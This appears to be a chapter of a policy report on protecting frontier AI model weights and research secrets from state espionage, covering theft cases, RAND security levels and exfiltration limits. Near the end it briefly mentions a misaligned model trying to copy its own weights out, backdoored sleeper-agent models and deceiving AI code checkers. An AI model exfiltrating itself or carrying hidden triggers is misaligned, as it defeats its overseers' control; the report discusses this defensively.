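A separate indictment, from 2018, alleged that officers from the same branch recruited staff at a French engine maker's office in Suzhou. One employee allegedly used a USB drive from an intelligence officer to infect a company computer with malware. Xu's methods were patient and professional, and they could also work on AI researchers, who give talks abroad at least as often as aviation engineers do.

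### Two thefts of chip designs

In 2018 US prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua with stealing memory-chip technology from the American company Micron. They alleged that an engineer at Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary used USB drives and cloud storage to take more than 900 files before joining UMC, which was developing memory chips for Jinhua. When UMC's IT department found Micron material on an employee's computer, a manager approved two laptops kept off the company network so that staff could keep using the files unnoticed.

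UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua, a state-owned company that stood to gain from the stolen designs, denied wrongdoing. A judge acquitted it in 2024 after a trial without a jury, because prosecutors had not proved that it was guilty of the theft.

Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to stealing trade secrets from a research company near Los Angeles. He had joined the company in January 2023 to manage the design of custom chips for infrared sensors. Over about a month, he moved more than 3,600 files onto personal storage devices, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches from space. Investigators also found that he had repeatedly applied to Chinese talent programmes between 2014 and 2022.

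Gong's interest in working with the Chinese state was therefore documented before he took the job. But his motives may have been mixed. He transferred about half the files off the network after he had accepted a job at a competitor, and he did not plead guilty to economic espionage.

### The Microsoft key

In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft and the US government linked to China stole email without recruiting anyone, as far as investigators could tell. They had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft's servers used to create the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so they could make tokens of their own. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the hackers use it to get into business and government accounts too.

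The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to study major attacks. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the hackers had entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. China denied involvement, and its foreign ministry called the United States the world's biggest hacking empire.

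Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. It had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a major outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers got the key.

The State Department's own security staff raised the alarm. The department had paid extra for detailed access logs, which customers on cheaper plans did not have, and had written a rule that flagged unusual reading of mailboxes.

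In a similar theft in 2024, a state-linked hacker used a stolen key to get past the Treasury's protections and reach unclassified data, in an attack connected to the department's supplier BeyondTrust, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Chinese state-backed group Salt Typhoon has also broken into major American telephone and internet companies, Dark Reading reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating that campaign in January 2025 when the Trump administration dismissed its members.

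### How many cases are there?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, keeps the best-known public count. Its *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000* listed 224 reported cases in the 2023 edition, or about ten a year. Where CSIS could identify the people involved and their aims, 49 per cent of the cases involved Chinese government or military personnel and 41 per cent involved private Chinese citizens. About 46 per cent involved hacking. More than half of the cases targeted commercial technology, and 29 per cent targeted military technology.

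CSIS compiles its list from public reports. It leaves out spying on American companies inside China, more than 50 cases of smuggling restricted goods, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that American companies brought against Chinese ones. These exclusions make the list more useful as a count of spying, but it still includes accusations as well as convictions. Some of the accusations may fail in court, as several prosecutions of scientists did. Ding's case would probably still qualify for such a list after the judge's ruling.

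These figures don't measure how much spying goes undetected. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case on China about every 12 hours. That would be roughly 700 a year, about 70 times as many as CSIS adds to its list. Many investigations find nothing, and others stay secret, so the true number of successful operations could be far from either figure.

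Lawsuits between American companies should not be counted as foreign spying, although the thefts can look identical. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before he left and started a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence, but President Trump later pardoned him. In August 2025 xAI accused a former engineer of taking secrets to OpenAI. Neither case involved a foreign state, but both show that companies have trouble stopping a determined employee, whoever receives the secrets.

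### Which defences would have worked?

| Case | How the secrets left, or were meant to | Defences most likely to stop it | Were state powers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Uploads to a personal account | Air gap, monitoring of copying | No |
| Micron | USB drives and cloud storage | No removable media, monitoring of copying | No |
| Gong | Personal storage devices | No removable media, vetting | Mostly no |
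| Xu | An engineer's laptop, at a meeting abroad | Reporting of foreign contacts, no files on portable computers | Yes |
| Microsoft key | Forged logins over the internet | Regular replacement of keys, better logs | Not to prevent it |

An air gap would have blocked Ding's uploads, since his laptop would have had no route to his personal account. A ban on removable media would have made no difference, because he did not use any. A background check when Google hired him would probably have found nothing, as he started stealing three years later. Continued vetting would have had a better chance of catching him if it had required him to report outside jobs and explain the five months he spent in China.

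Google could have caught Ding by searching its logs for employees who sent hundreds of documents to personal accounts. It could also have required a second person's approval for large transfers. But Ding copied slowly, so a colleague who saw only a few pages at a time might have approved each transfer.

The chip thefts were simpler. If the companies had blocked copying to unapproved drives, as many companies already do, Gong and the Micron engineer would have had to find another method. The engineer would also have had to evade monitoring to use cloud storage. Gong's history was harder for an employer to discover, because a personnel department lacked the legal powers that investigators used to search his records. Government vetting might have found his applications to the talent programmes before he was hired.

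A state service got past the security of one of the world's richest technology companies through weaknesses the company could have fixed. Microsoft could have replaced its old key on schedule and stopped consumer keys from opening government accounts. Two-person approval might have protected the key against a dishonest employee, but it would not have stopped hackers who could copy the key without anyone's approval. An air gap would not suit an email service, which has to be online.

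GE could train its engineers to report suspicious invitations and forbid them to travel with sensitive files, but only the government could have the FBI run a double agent, ask Belgium to arrest Xu, a foreign intelligence officer, and put him on trial. The government did this with GE's help and without taking over the company.

Secrecy law gives the government another power that companies lack. If Ding's files had been classified defence information, prosecutors could have charged him under the Espionage Act, which makes it a crime to keep such material without permission. They would not have had to show that he intended to benefit China when he copied it. Sentences can also be much heavier. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents online, received 15 years in 2024. The law also applies to private contractors' staff, so the government could extend it to AI companies without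 merging them.

In most of these cases, companies seem to have been unwilling rather than unable to protect themselves properly. But the sample is badly skewed towards careless thieves, who are easier to discover. The chip thefts and Xu's approach to GE also look far smaller than an OC5 attack, the top class on RAND's scale. The cases therefore give good reason to think a well-run company could stop many thefts, but we can't infer from them whether it could withstand China's best effort.

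### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of November 2026, no government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. In the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper writes that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are known. Harris and Harris's anonymous sources said otherwise, but nobody has publicly confirmed their account.

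Some weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access to an older model from the French company Mistral leaked that model. Neither was the most capable model of its time, and no state seems to have been involved.

The closest publicly known case at a frontier lab is a break-in at OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained some research secrets by copying staff discussions about its technology. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later from the *New York Times*, which reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built its models.

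American officials have made more specific accusations about distillation, which doesn't involve stealing a model's weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes their September warning about it. The five headline findings in the House Committee on Homeland Security's November report do not include Chinese theft of weights, but the report also has a classified annex, so Congress may know more than the public findings show.

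A lab whose model weights were stolen could have strong reasons not to disclose it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every attempt they knew of by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. When Reuters reported on the letters, none of the companies had replied to its request for comment.

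## What would it take to keep model weights from a top intelligence service?

To run a model, a lab has to load its weights, unencrypted, into chips. This makes them harder to protect than a file locked in a vault and never used, which a lab could keep from almost any spy. Most of the defences that experts propose therefore limit which people, programs and cables can reach the chips.

### Where the weights go

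RAND (2024), which introduced the SL scale, covers five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, a service open to the public, and use on a customer's own machines.

During training, thousands of chips hold parts of the weights and keep updating them. The software regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy months of work. The engineers who run the training, the cluster's administrators, and much of the software on its machines can access the weights. RAND warns that labs may forget about old checkpoints and leave them poorly guarded.

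Researchers then adjust the trained model or study its inner workings. They often want to run their own code next to the weights, which is convenient but gives a dishonest or hacked researcher an easy way to copy the weights. Researchers sometimes keep weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expected labs to confine the weights to data centres.

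For ordinary work, employees and AI agents only need to send the model requests and read its answers. The servers running the model still need the weights, so anyone who controls those servers may be able to copy the weights.

Serving a model to the public spreads its weights furthest, because a lab with many customers runs copies in many data centres, often ones that other companies own. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses all three big American cloud companies and chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each with its own security design. A thief can target whichever design is weakest. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the lab also has to trust the customer's staff, as Mistral found when one of its models leaked.

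Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between buildings, but chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs explain in a paper that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models.

The best available substitute is confidential computing, in which a server gets the keys only after its hardware proves that it is running approved software. The data then stays shielded from the rest of the machine. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for full use in mid-2024. Anthropic describes it as part of its effort to protect Claude's weights.

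### Thirty-eight ways to steal them

RAND's team interviewed more than 30 experts and searched the record of known attacks for methods that could help someone steal weights. It found 38, in nine categories:

| Category | Methods | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Uses software flaws to take control of a machine |
| Stealing logins | 4 | Tricks staff, guesses passwords or finds exposed ones |
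| Undermining access controls | 4 | Breaks the login or encryption system itself |
| Going around the defences | 3 | Finds a careless setting, a forgotten copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits flaws in AI software or learns about the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Crosses air gaps, taps cables or picks up signals that equipment gives off |
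| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines, by anything from a hidden device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises equipment, code or services that the lab buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants an insider |

The experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They judged eight methods to be beyond the ability of criminals and other attackers up to OC3, but feasible for a leading state. A company that has prepared only for criminals may therefore have no defence against these eight.

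The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states, especially about how many secret software flaws a state has available and how much it can learn from a machine's emissions. RAND thinks its ratings may be too low, because many of the national security experts it spoke to said most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

Strength in one category of security does not make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. The lab has to improve every category to resist a stronger attacker, so the cost of security rises steeply as the attacker gets stronger.

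### What changes from SL3 to SL5

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should stop | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Most standard operations by leading states | Most top-priority operations by leading states |
| Weights stored on | A few restricted, dedicated machines | Isolated machines with a hardware limit on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, except for public service |
| Main technical safeguard | Simple, closely reviewed software around the weights | Critical protections built into hardware | Mathematical checks of key hardware |
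| Staff | Several people approve sensitive access | The lab occasionally tests employees' integrity | Everyone works under supervision |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL3 the lab mainly tries to reduce the damage one insider can do. It gives fewer people access to the weights and makes those who still have access go through software that lets them use the weights without copying them. These measures would also obstruct a hacker who has taken over an employee's account.

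At SL4, the lab has to assume that the attacker knows of many unfixed software flaws, so software-only protections may fail. RAND wants critical limits built into hardware and wants the lab to vet its investors. SL5 adds protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and software and hardware suppliers must be in-house or extremely reliable.

A simple calculation shows why RAND wants so many layers. If each layer independently had an even chance of stopping an attack, two layers would stop 75 per cent of attacks, four about 94 per cent, and eight 99.6 per cent. But if one dishonest administrator could switch off five of the eight, the remaining three would stop only 87.5 per cent. Layers protect much less if they depend on the same person, supplier or piece of code.

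RAND defines SL5, its highest security level, as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations, so even SL5 may not stop them all. Some of its experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether labs had to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. Nobody has published a test that could settle these disputes, so the benchmarks are informed opinion about what should work.

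### Size as a defence

How well the size of the weights protects them depends on how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is:

copying time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
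| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy the model's weights overnight. At 1 megabit per second, copying them would take three months, even if he used the whole connection. If he used only a tenth of it to avoid attention, he would need two and a half years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

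A hardware limit keeps working after other defences have failed. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, points out that a hacker who controls every computer on a network still can't send more data through a cable than it can carry. A lab can therefore calculate the minimum time needed to steal the weights over that cable without knowing how the attacker got in.

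RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and cheap, while others said it would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use. Both sides may be right, depending on how many people use the model. If 1,000 employees each receive ten tokens a second (a token is a piece of a word, about four bytes of text), the answers need about 320 kilobits per second, which fits easily under a limit of 1 megabit per second. A million customers receiving text at the same rate would need 320 megabits per second, and a connection that fast could carry the weights out in about seven hours.

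Spreading those customers over 100 sites, each with a low limit, would not slow an attacker who had broken into all of them. Each site would hold a full copy of the weights, so the attacker could take a different hundredth from each and again finish in about seven hours. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore works much better for models used internally than for models served to the public.

Several things can defeat the limit even inside a closed project:

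- **Another way out.** An insider can carry a terabyte out of the building on a drive that fits in a pocket.
- **A smaller file.** A version stored at half a byte per parameter takes half as long to copy. An attacker might also train a smaller imitation inside the network and take that instead.
- **A stolen key.** A machine's emissions usually carry too little information to leak the weights, but RAND notes that they could leak a decryption key. A thief with the key could then use an encrypted copy from somewhere less secure.
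- **A second copy.** The limit does nothing for a forgotten checkpoint outside the protected area.

### A draft standard for SL5

The most detailed public plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data centre operators. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) concentrates on measures that labs need to start on years in advance. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though not all of them necessarily endorse the standard.

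The draft is mainly for a lab close to automating AI research. The draft predicts that, at that point, a lab's models will become more valuable for internal research than for sale. The lab would put its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which could include several data centres and offices. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

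Inside this network, the lab would keep the weights in smaller isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single building and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Every program would have to be tested and digitally signed before running there, so researchers could no longer try out new code beside the weights. They and their AI agents would run experiments elsewhere on the network. Hardware would limit the data sent out of each enclave, and the lab would move anything too large for that limit on encrypted drives.

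The buildings would follow an adapted version of the government's rules for SCIFs, the secure facilities where it handles classified information. Staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors and leave wireless devices outside. Metal shielding would block electronic emissions, with extra shielding around the racks that hold weights. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels could enter unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

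An air gap makes theft harder but not impossible, and it still needs to be monitored. The US government tests many of its Secret and Top Secret networks to see whether data can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections on such networks occurred about 300 times a year. RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 malware families that used USB drives to cross air gaps over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them.

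Thiergart and colleagues openly list what they have not solved:

- **Vetting.** They do not know whether private background checks can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether labs will need government clearances or new legal powers.
- **Training across several sites.** They are unsure whether any encrypted long-distance connection is safe from a top state. If labs had to move the weights on physical drives, training one model in several places might become impossible.
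- **Poisoned data.** A project needs outside data, and an enemy could hide material in it that corrupts a model. The draft requires labs to hold new data in a separate area and screen it, but no screening method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker.
- **Missing numbers.** The draft does not say how low the limit on outgoing data should be.
- **Inspection.** A lab's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the authors question whether that is as trustworthy as government approval.

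Vetting matters most to the question of centralization. The authors call their clearance system the strongest that private companies can feasibly build, yet still think companies may need the state's help. They also mention an NSA-certified class of encryption device and a government programme for trusted chip factories. An ordinary company can't simply buy access to either, but government contractors can use both, so a lab might get them through a contract without giving up its independence.

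### Centres that only run models

In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It added that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that SL5 data centres could already be built with proven technology.

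The conclusions are compatible because they concern different systems. The 2024 judgement was about systems that use standard products and stay connected to the internet. The 2026 design is for a special building with very limited connections, which only runs a finished model. (Running a model is called inference.)

The design divides the centre into strictly separated parts, so an attacker who gets into one does not automatically reach the weights in another. Data moves between parts through data diodes, devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction. A model that answers questions needs at least one route in and one route out. A diode on the incoming route stops anyone from extracting weights through it, but the lab still has to guard the outgoing route.

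Engineers would also use formal verification to check the most important parts. This means proving mathematically that a design obeys stated rules in every case, not just the cases someone tests. It works best on small, simple components, which is one reason the designers want as few features as possible. Flaws can still get through if the rules are incomplete or the manufactured device differs from the design.

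This protection severely restricts what the centre can do. Its software stays fixed, few people can enter, and it has little contact with other networks. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the restrictions limit wider use. The lab would have to train its models elsewhere. A more extreme version would build the weights permanently into the chip. MIRI considers that possible in theory but too inflexible for an industry that keeps releasing new models.

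RAND's claim is encouraging, but it concerns only a design. RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step. Combining proven parts can create new weaknesses, and nobody has yet shown publicly that a complete centre of this kind can withstand a state's attack.

Even a perfectly secure inference centre would protect only part of an AGI project. It could protect a finished model that officials use for intelligence or defence. But in the scenario Aschenbrenner most fears, the most valuable model does AI research, and researchers constantly retrain it and test changes. Its weights would be in training clusters much of the time, and defences there are less developed.

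Most existing data centres fall far short of either design. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the AI data centres now planned are not on track to withstand the most advanced state attackers. The institute also expects companies to build many of them outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. Some protections are harder, and sometimes impossible, to add after construction.

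### Chips and other supplies

Even if a lab isolates its network perfectly, a rival can still get in through the equipment the lab buys. RAND describes how the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines, and weakened its products so that they could read customers' messages. Less important suppliers can also give attackers a way in. Attackers once got into the network of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and air conditioning contractor.

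AI chips are a particularly attractive target because the weights have to be unencrypted inside them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They want chips that verify all the code they run, encrypt data sent to other chips and block the host computer from accessing their memory. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some of this protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial security claims for AI chips do not cover physical attacks. Current chips also cannot prevent approved operations that are harmless individually from leaking data when combined.

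Labs can't add these features after they buy the chips, so they have to ask for them while the chipmaker is still designing them. A government project would have to ask the same few manufacturers, though as a large customer with legal powers it might get a faster answer.

Inspecting chips helps, but it is much better at finding widespread tampering than a few altered chips. Suppose a project buys 100,000 chips and an enemy has tampered with ten. If engineers inspect 1,000 at random, and would recognize any tampering they saw, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. For an even chance, they would need to inspect about 6,700. The altered chips would also need a way to send data out, so limits on outgoing traffic would remain useful.

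Chinese-made components are a danger, as Harris and Harris warned, but avoiding them would not be enough, because AI software also depends on code from many outside developers. RAND reports that attackers slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for building AI models. The component copied sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

### Recovering weights through a public service

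Every answer from a model contains a little information about its weights, so in theory someone could work them out by asking enough questions. RAND calls this model extraction, and its experts' opinions on how feasible it is ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. In an older example, repeated queries could reveal the secret key of an algorithm that mobile phones used to identify themselves to their networks, even though its designers had tried to prevent this kind of attack.

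The size of the weights also makes them hard to reconstruct from the model's answers. If a model chooses each token from about 100,000 possibilities, one token can carry at most about 17 bits of information. Anthropic accused Chinese labs of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude. If every answer had been 1,000 tokens long, together they would contain at most about 270 billion bits. That is about 3 per cent of the information needed to reproduce the one-terabyte model exactly, unless its weights could be heavily compressed. Each answer carries much more information if the service also gives customers the probability the model assigned to each alternative token.

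A rival may not need an exact copy of the weights, and distillation takes far less information than reconstructing them. A partial copy might also have some value, although RAND treats that as an open question.

Labs can slow both methods by limiting how many questions each customer can ask and by rewording answers before sending them. RAND's SL5 benchmark also requires the model to take the same time over every answer, so that response times reveal nothing. But a limit on each customer does little against a rival that uses thousands of accounts, as Anthropic says the Chinese labs did.

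### AI that finds software flaws

Top intelligence services have an advantage over other hackers partly because they keep a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. RAND reports that zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between someone finding such a flaw and an outsider discovering it too. China also requires researchers to report newly found flaws to the state before they tell the maker.

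The number of flaws matters because a lab can design its defences to survive one or two unknown flaws, but an attacker with 50 may be able to defeat the main system, its backup and the software that monitors both. RAND therefore asks for more layers and more hardware protection at the higher levels.

If AI makes zero-days much easier to find, more groups could stockpile many of them. A criminal gang might then be able to do things that RAND thought only states could do in 2024, and a lab built to SL3 would be less safe than its rating implied. States would benefit too, because they could search for flaws in the specific programs a lab uses without having to rely on flaws in common products.

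The same technology also lets defenders search their own code for flaws first. Each flaw they fix may make an exploit in an attacker's stockpile useless, perhaps years earlier than the attacker expected. RAND already asks labs to look for zero-days themselves at SL4 and SL5. A frontier lab may have an advantage because it can use its newest model for this work before anyone outside has access to it. A rival that steals the weights gets the same tool and can remove any safeguards.

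Finding a flaw only helps the defender if somebody fixes it. Hackers began one break-in at the password company LastPass by exploiting a flaw in software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. A lab can fix its own programs quickly, but it has to wait for other companies to fix theirs. AI may therefore favour attackers as long as labs depend on a lot of software made by others.

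This strengthens the case for small, simple systems like RAND's inference centre. An AI has fewer places to look for flaws in a short program, and engineers may be able to prove that some kinds of flaw are absent. But a serious flaw, if found, may be hard to correct in a centre designed to keep its software unchanged.

Labs that use AI for security also have to protect that AI. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could write code to deceive a model that checks it for danger. They also treat the lab's own models as possible insider threats, since a misaligned or compromised model might try to copy its weights out of the lab. A hardware limit on outgoing data would slow such a model as much as a human thief, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to this threat.

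## What would it take to keep research ideas secret?

Limiting how fast data can leave a building does almost nothing to protect a research idea. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief would need two and a half years to copy a one-terabyte model, but only about a quarter of a second to send a 3,000-character description of a new training method. He could also memorise the description and avoid using the network at all.

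Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's study of this problem in July 2026. It covers methods for training a model, adjusting it afterwards and running it for users.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND's security levels for model weights require a lab to keep the weights on servers and off laptops from SL2 upwards, which rules out many kinds of attack. A lab can't confine ideas in this way, because people have to think and talk about them. One training method may exist in code, a design document, a chat between two engineers and the memories of the people who developed it. A thief needs only one of these, and each requires a different defence.

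Simple ideas are harder to keep secret than complicated ones. A trick for tuning a model may take only a few sentences to explain, while a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. One of their examples is the attention mechanism central to the transformer, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

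Even a single measurement can be worth hiding. Situational Awareness recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish results showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. He had no American figures to check his own against, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner, who wrote Situational Awareness, thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb. That may be too strong, but Fermi's silence clearly helped, and Szilard had no legal power to compel it.

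### Whom RAND asked

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts attending and another ten taking part separately. Participants judged which classes of attacker could use each method of theft and how well defences would work against it. The team turned these answers into scores from 1 to 5, looked for where the attackers seemed stronger than the defences, and adjusted its security levels accordingly. It also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

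Most of the 20 were security specialists. Three had expertise in human spying and only one in AI research, so the group was much better placed to judge the threats than how much the defences would disrupt research. The scores also can't be checked by outsiders, because they are missing from the appendix that is supposed to contain them. Like RAND's levels for weights, they are based on informed opinion.

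### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

The team identified 44 methods of attack, in the same nine categories that RAND had used for weights. Thirty-eight of them carry over from weights. The other six matter mainly because people can see, hear or remember an idea:

| New method | How it works | Evidence or example |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | A spy steers a friendly conversation towards the secret | Conferences and dinners offer easy openings |
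| Former employees | People leave with methods in their heads | Some may not realise that what they know is secret |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone reads a screen or whiteboard in passing | In tests at 46 companies, 91 per cent of attempts succeeded |
| Surveillance from outside | A spy uses cameras, microphones or drones | US drug agents once read labels in a flat across the street by telescope |
| Surveillance from inside | A spy hides a device where people talk | A carved seal that the Soviets gave the US embassy in Moscow hid a microphone until 1952 |
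| Poisoned training data | A model behaves normally until a trigger makes it leak secrets | Anthropic built models that wrote insecure code when the year changed |

The last method, using a model to smuggle out research for a foreign state, is the most speculative. Anthropic showed that a model can hide a harmful behavior and keep it through standard safety training, but did not show that a model could smuggle out research.

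The experts worried most about spies getting secrets from people, whether through bribery, blackmail and planted insiders or from loyal employees who say too much in a talk or over a drink. They thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff.

A lab's own AI tools can also leak its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code might suggest a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The problem is likely to grow as labs give more research to AI agents. An agent that can read everything is more useful to researchers but undermines any attempt to limit what each of them knows.

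### From code words to on-site housing

The first two levels of RAND's scale, ISL1 and ISL2, are mostly ordinary good practice. Staff use encrypted devices, receive security training and share sensitive work only with teams that need it. Each higher level keeps these measures and adds more. A lab also has to protect its model weights to a suitable level, because they can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

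**ISL3** should stop criminal groups and most disloyal insiders. The lab divides its secrets into formal compartments, each with a code word, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software tracks what passes between compartments and flags unusual requests. Researchers may not use their own devices for secret work or plug in USB drives, and they must keep their desks clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these rules are within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

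ISL4 should stop most standard operations by a leading state. The lab runs its most sensitive production work on air-gapped networks and gives each compartment its own encryption keys. Researchers leave their phones outside, work without Wi-Fi and are searched on the way out. They need approval for foreign trips and must disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them. They can connect remotely only from a few approved offices. Security staff review their papers and social media, and the lab plants small false details in copies of documents to trace leaks.

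**ISL5** is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, though like SL5 it may not stop them all. Only people with clearance from a single country may see the most sensitive ideas, and they may discuss them only in approved secure areas. They can't work remotely, their travel is restricted, and the lab may require them to live on site or next door. Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments at a time, and transferring between them requires a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period. Data moves between compartments only on physical media, and two people must be present.

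### One method in three compartments

Suppose a lab invents a training method that needs only an eighth of the usual computing power. The method has three parts: a way of selecting data, a network architecture suited to that data, and a reinforcement learning scheme that rewards the model for completing tasks. For simplicity, assume that each part halves the computing power needed. The lab puts each part in its own compartment of 20 people.

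A spy in the data compartment can give a rival a twofold gain instead of an eightfold one. At the rate RAND reports for improvements in methods, that is about eight months of progress instead of 24. The stolen ideas might be worth even less if they work well only with the new architecture.

Compartments also make it less likely that a rival gets everything. Take a fairly high risk, in which each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a spy in any year, and run the project for five years. Each compartment then has 100 person-years of exposure:

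chance of a spy in one compartment = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

chance of a spy in all three = 0.095³ ≈ 0.1%

| Arrangement of the 60 people | Chance that a rival gets the whole method |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 26% |
| Three compartments, and nobody sees the whole | 0.1% |
| Three compartments, but four people see the whole | 2% |

The chance that a rival gets at least one part of the method is 26 per cent in every row. The figures assume that people become spies independently and that each spy learns everything in his own compartment but nothing outside it. They also leave out hacking and a rival's extra attention to the four people who knew everything. Most of the remaining risk of losing the whole method comes from those four.

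Keeping research ideas secret may be hard without compartments that limit who sees what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a researcher on a data team who wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. In a lab without compartments, a colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel. At ISL3, she gets a summary with the sensitive details removed. At the stricter ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, so her request goes through administrators. Two people then write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handover point.

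In the three-part example, the teams could no longer adjust the data and the architecture to suit each other in a single experiment. If a training run failed, no team could see enough to tell whether the cause was the data, the architecture or the rewards. They could exchange summaries, but a summary might leave out the detail that explained the failure. The teams might never have invented the method under these rules if doing so depended on someone noticing that the three parts worked well together.

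At ISL3 and above, the lab's systems can combine the secret parts only while a job runs and then restrict access to the result. This lets the lab train the full model without showing any one team all the code. But someone still has to work out why the model turned out as it did, and Los Alamos gave its scientists broad access for much the same reason.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed that compartments and careful staff management were essential, and they largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, but they disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic emissions were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against a state. The intelligence veterans may know of operations that never became public, but they may also overrate the kind of threat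 they spent their careers on.

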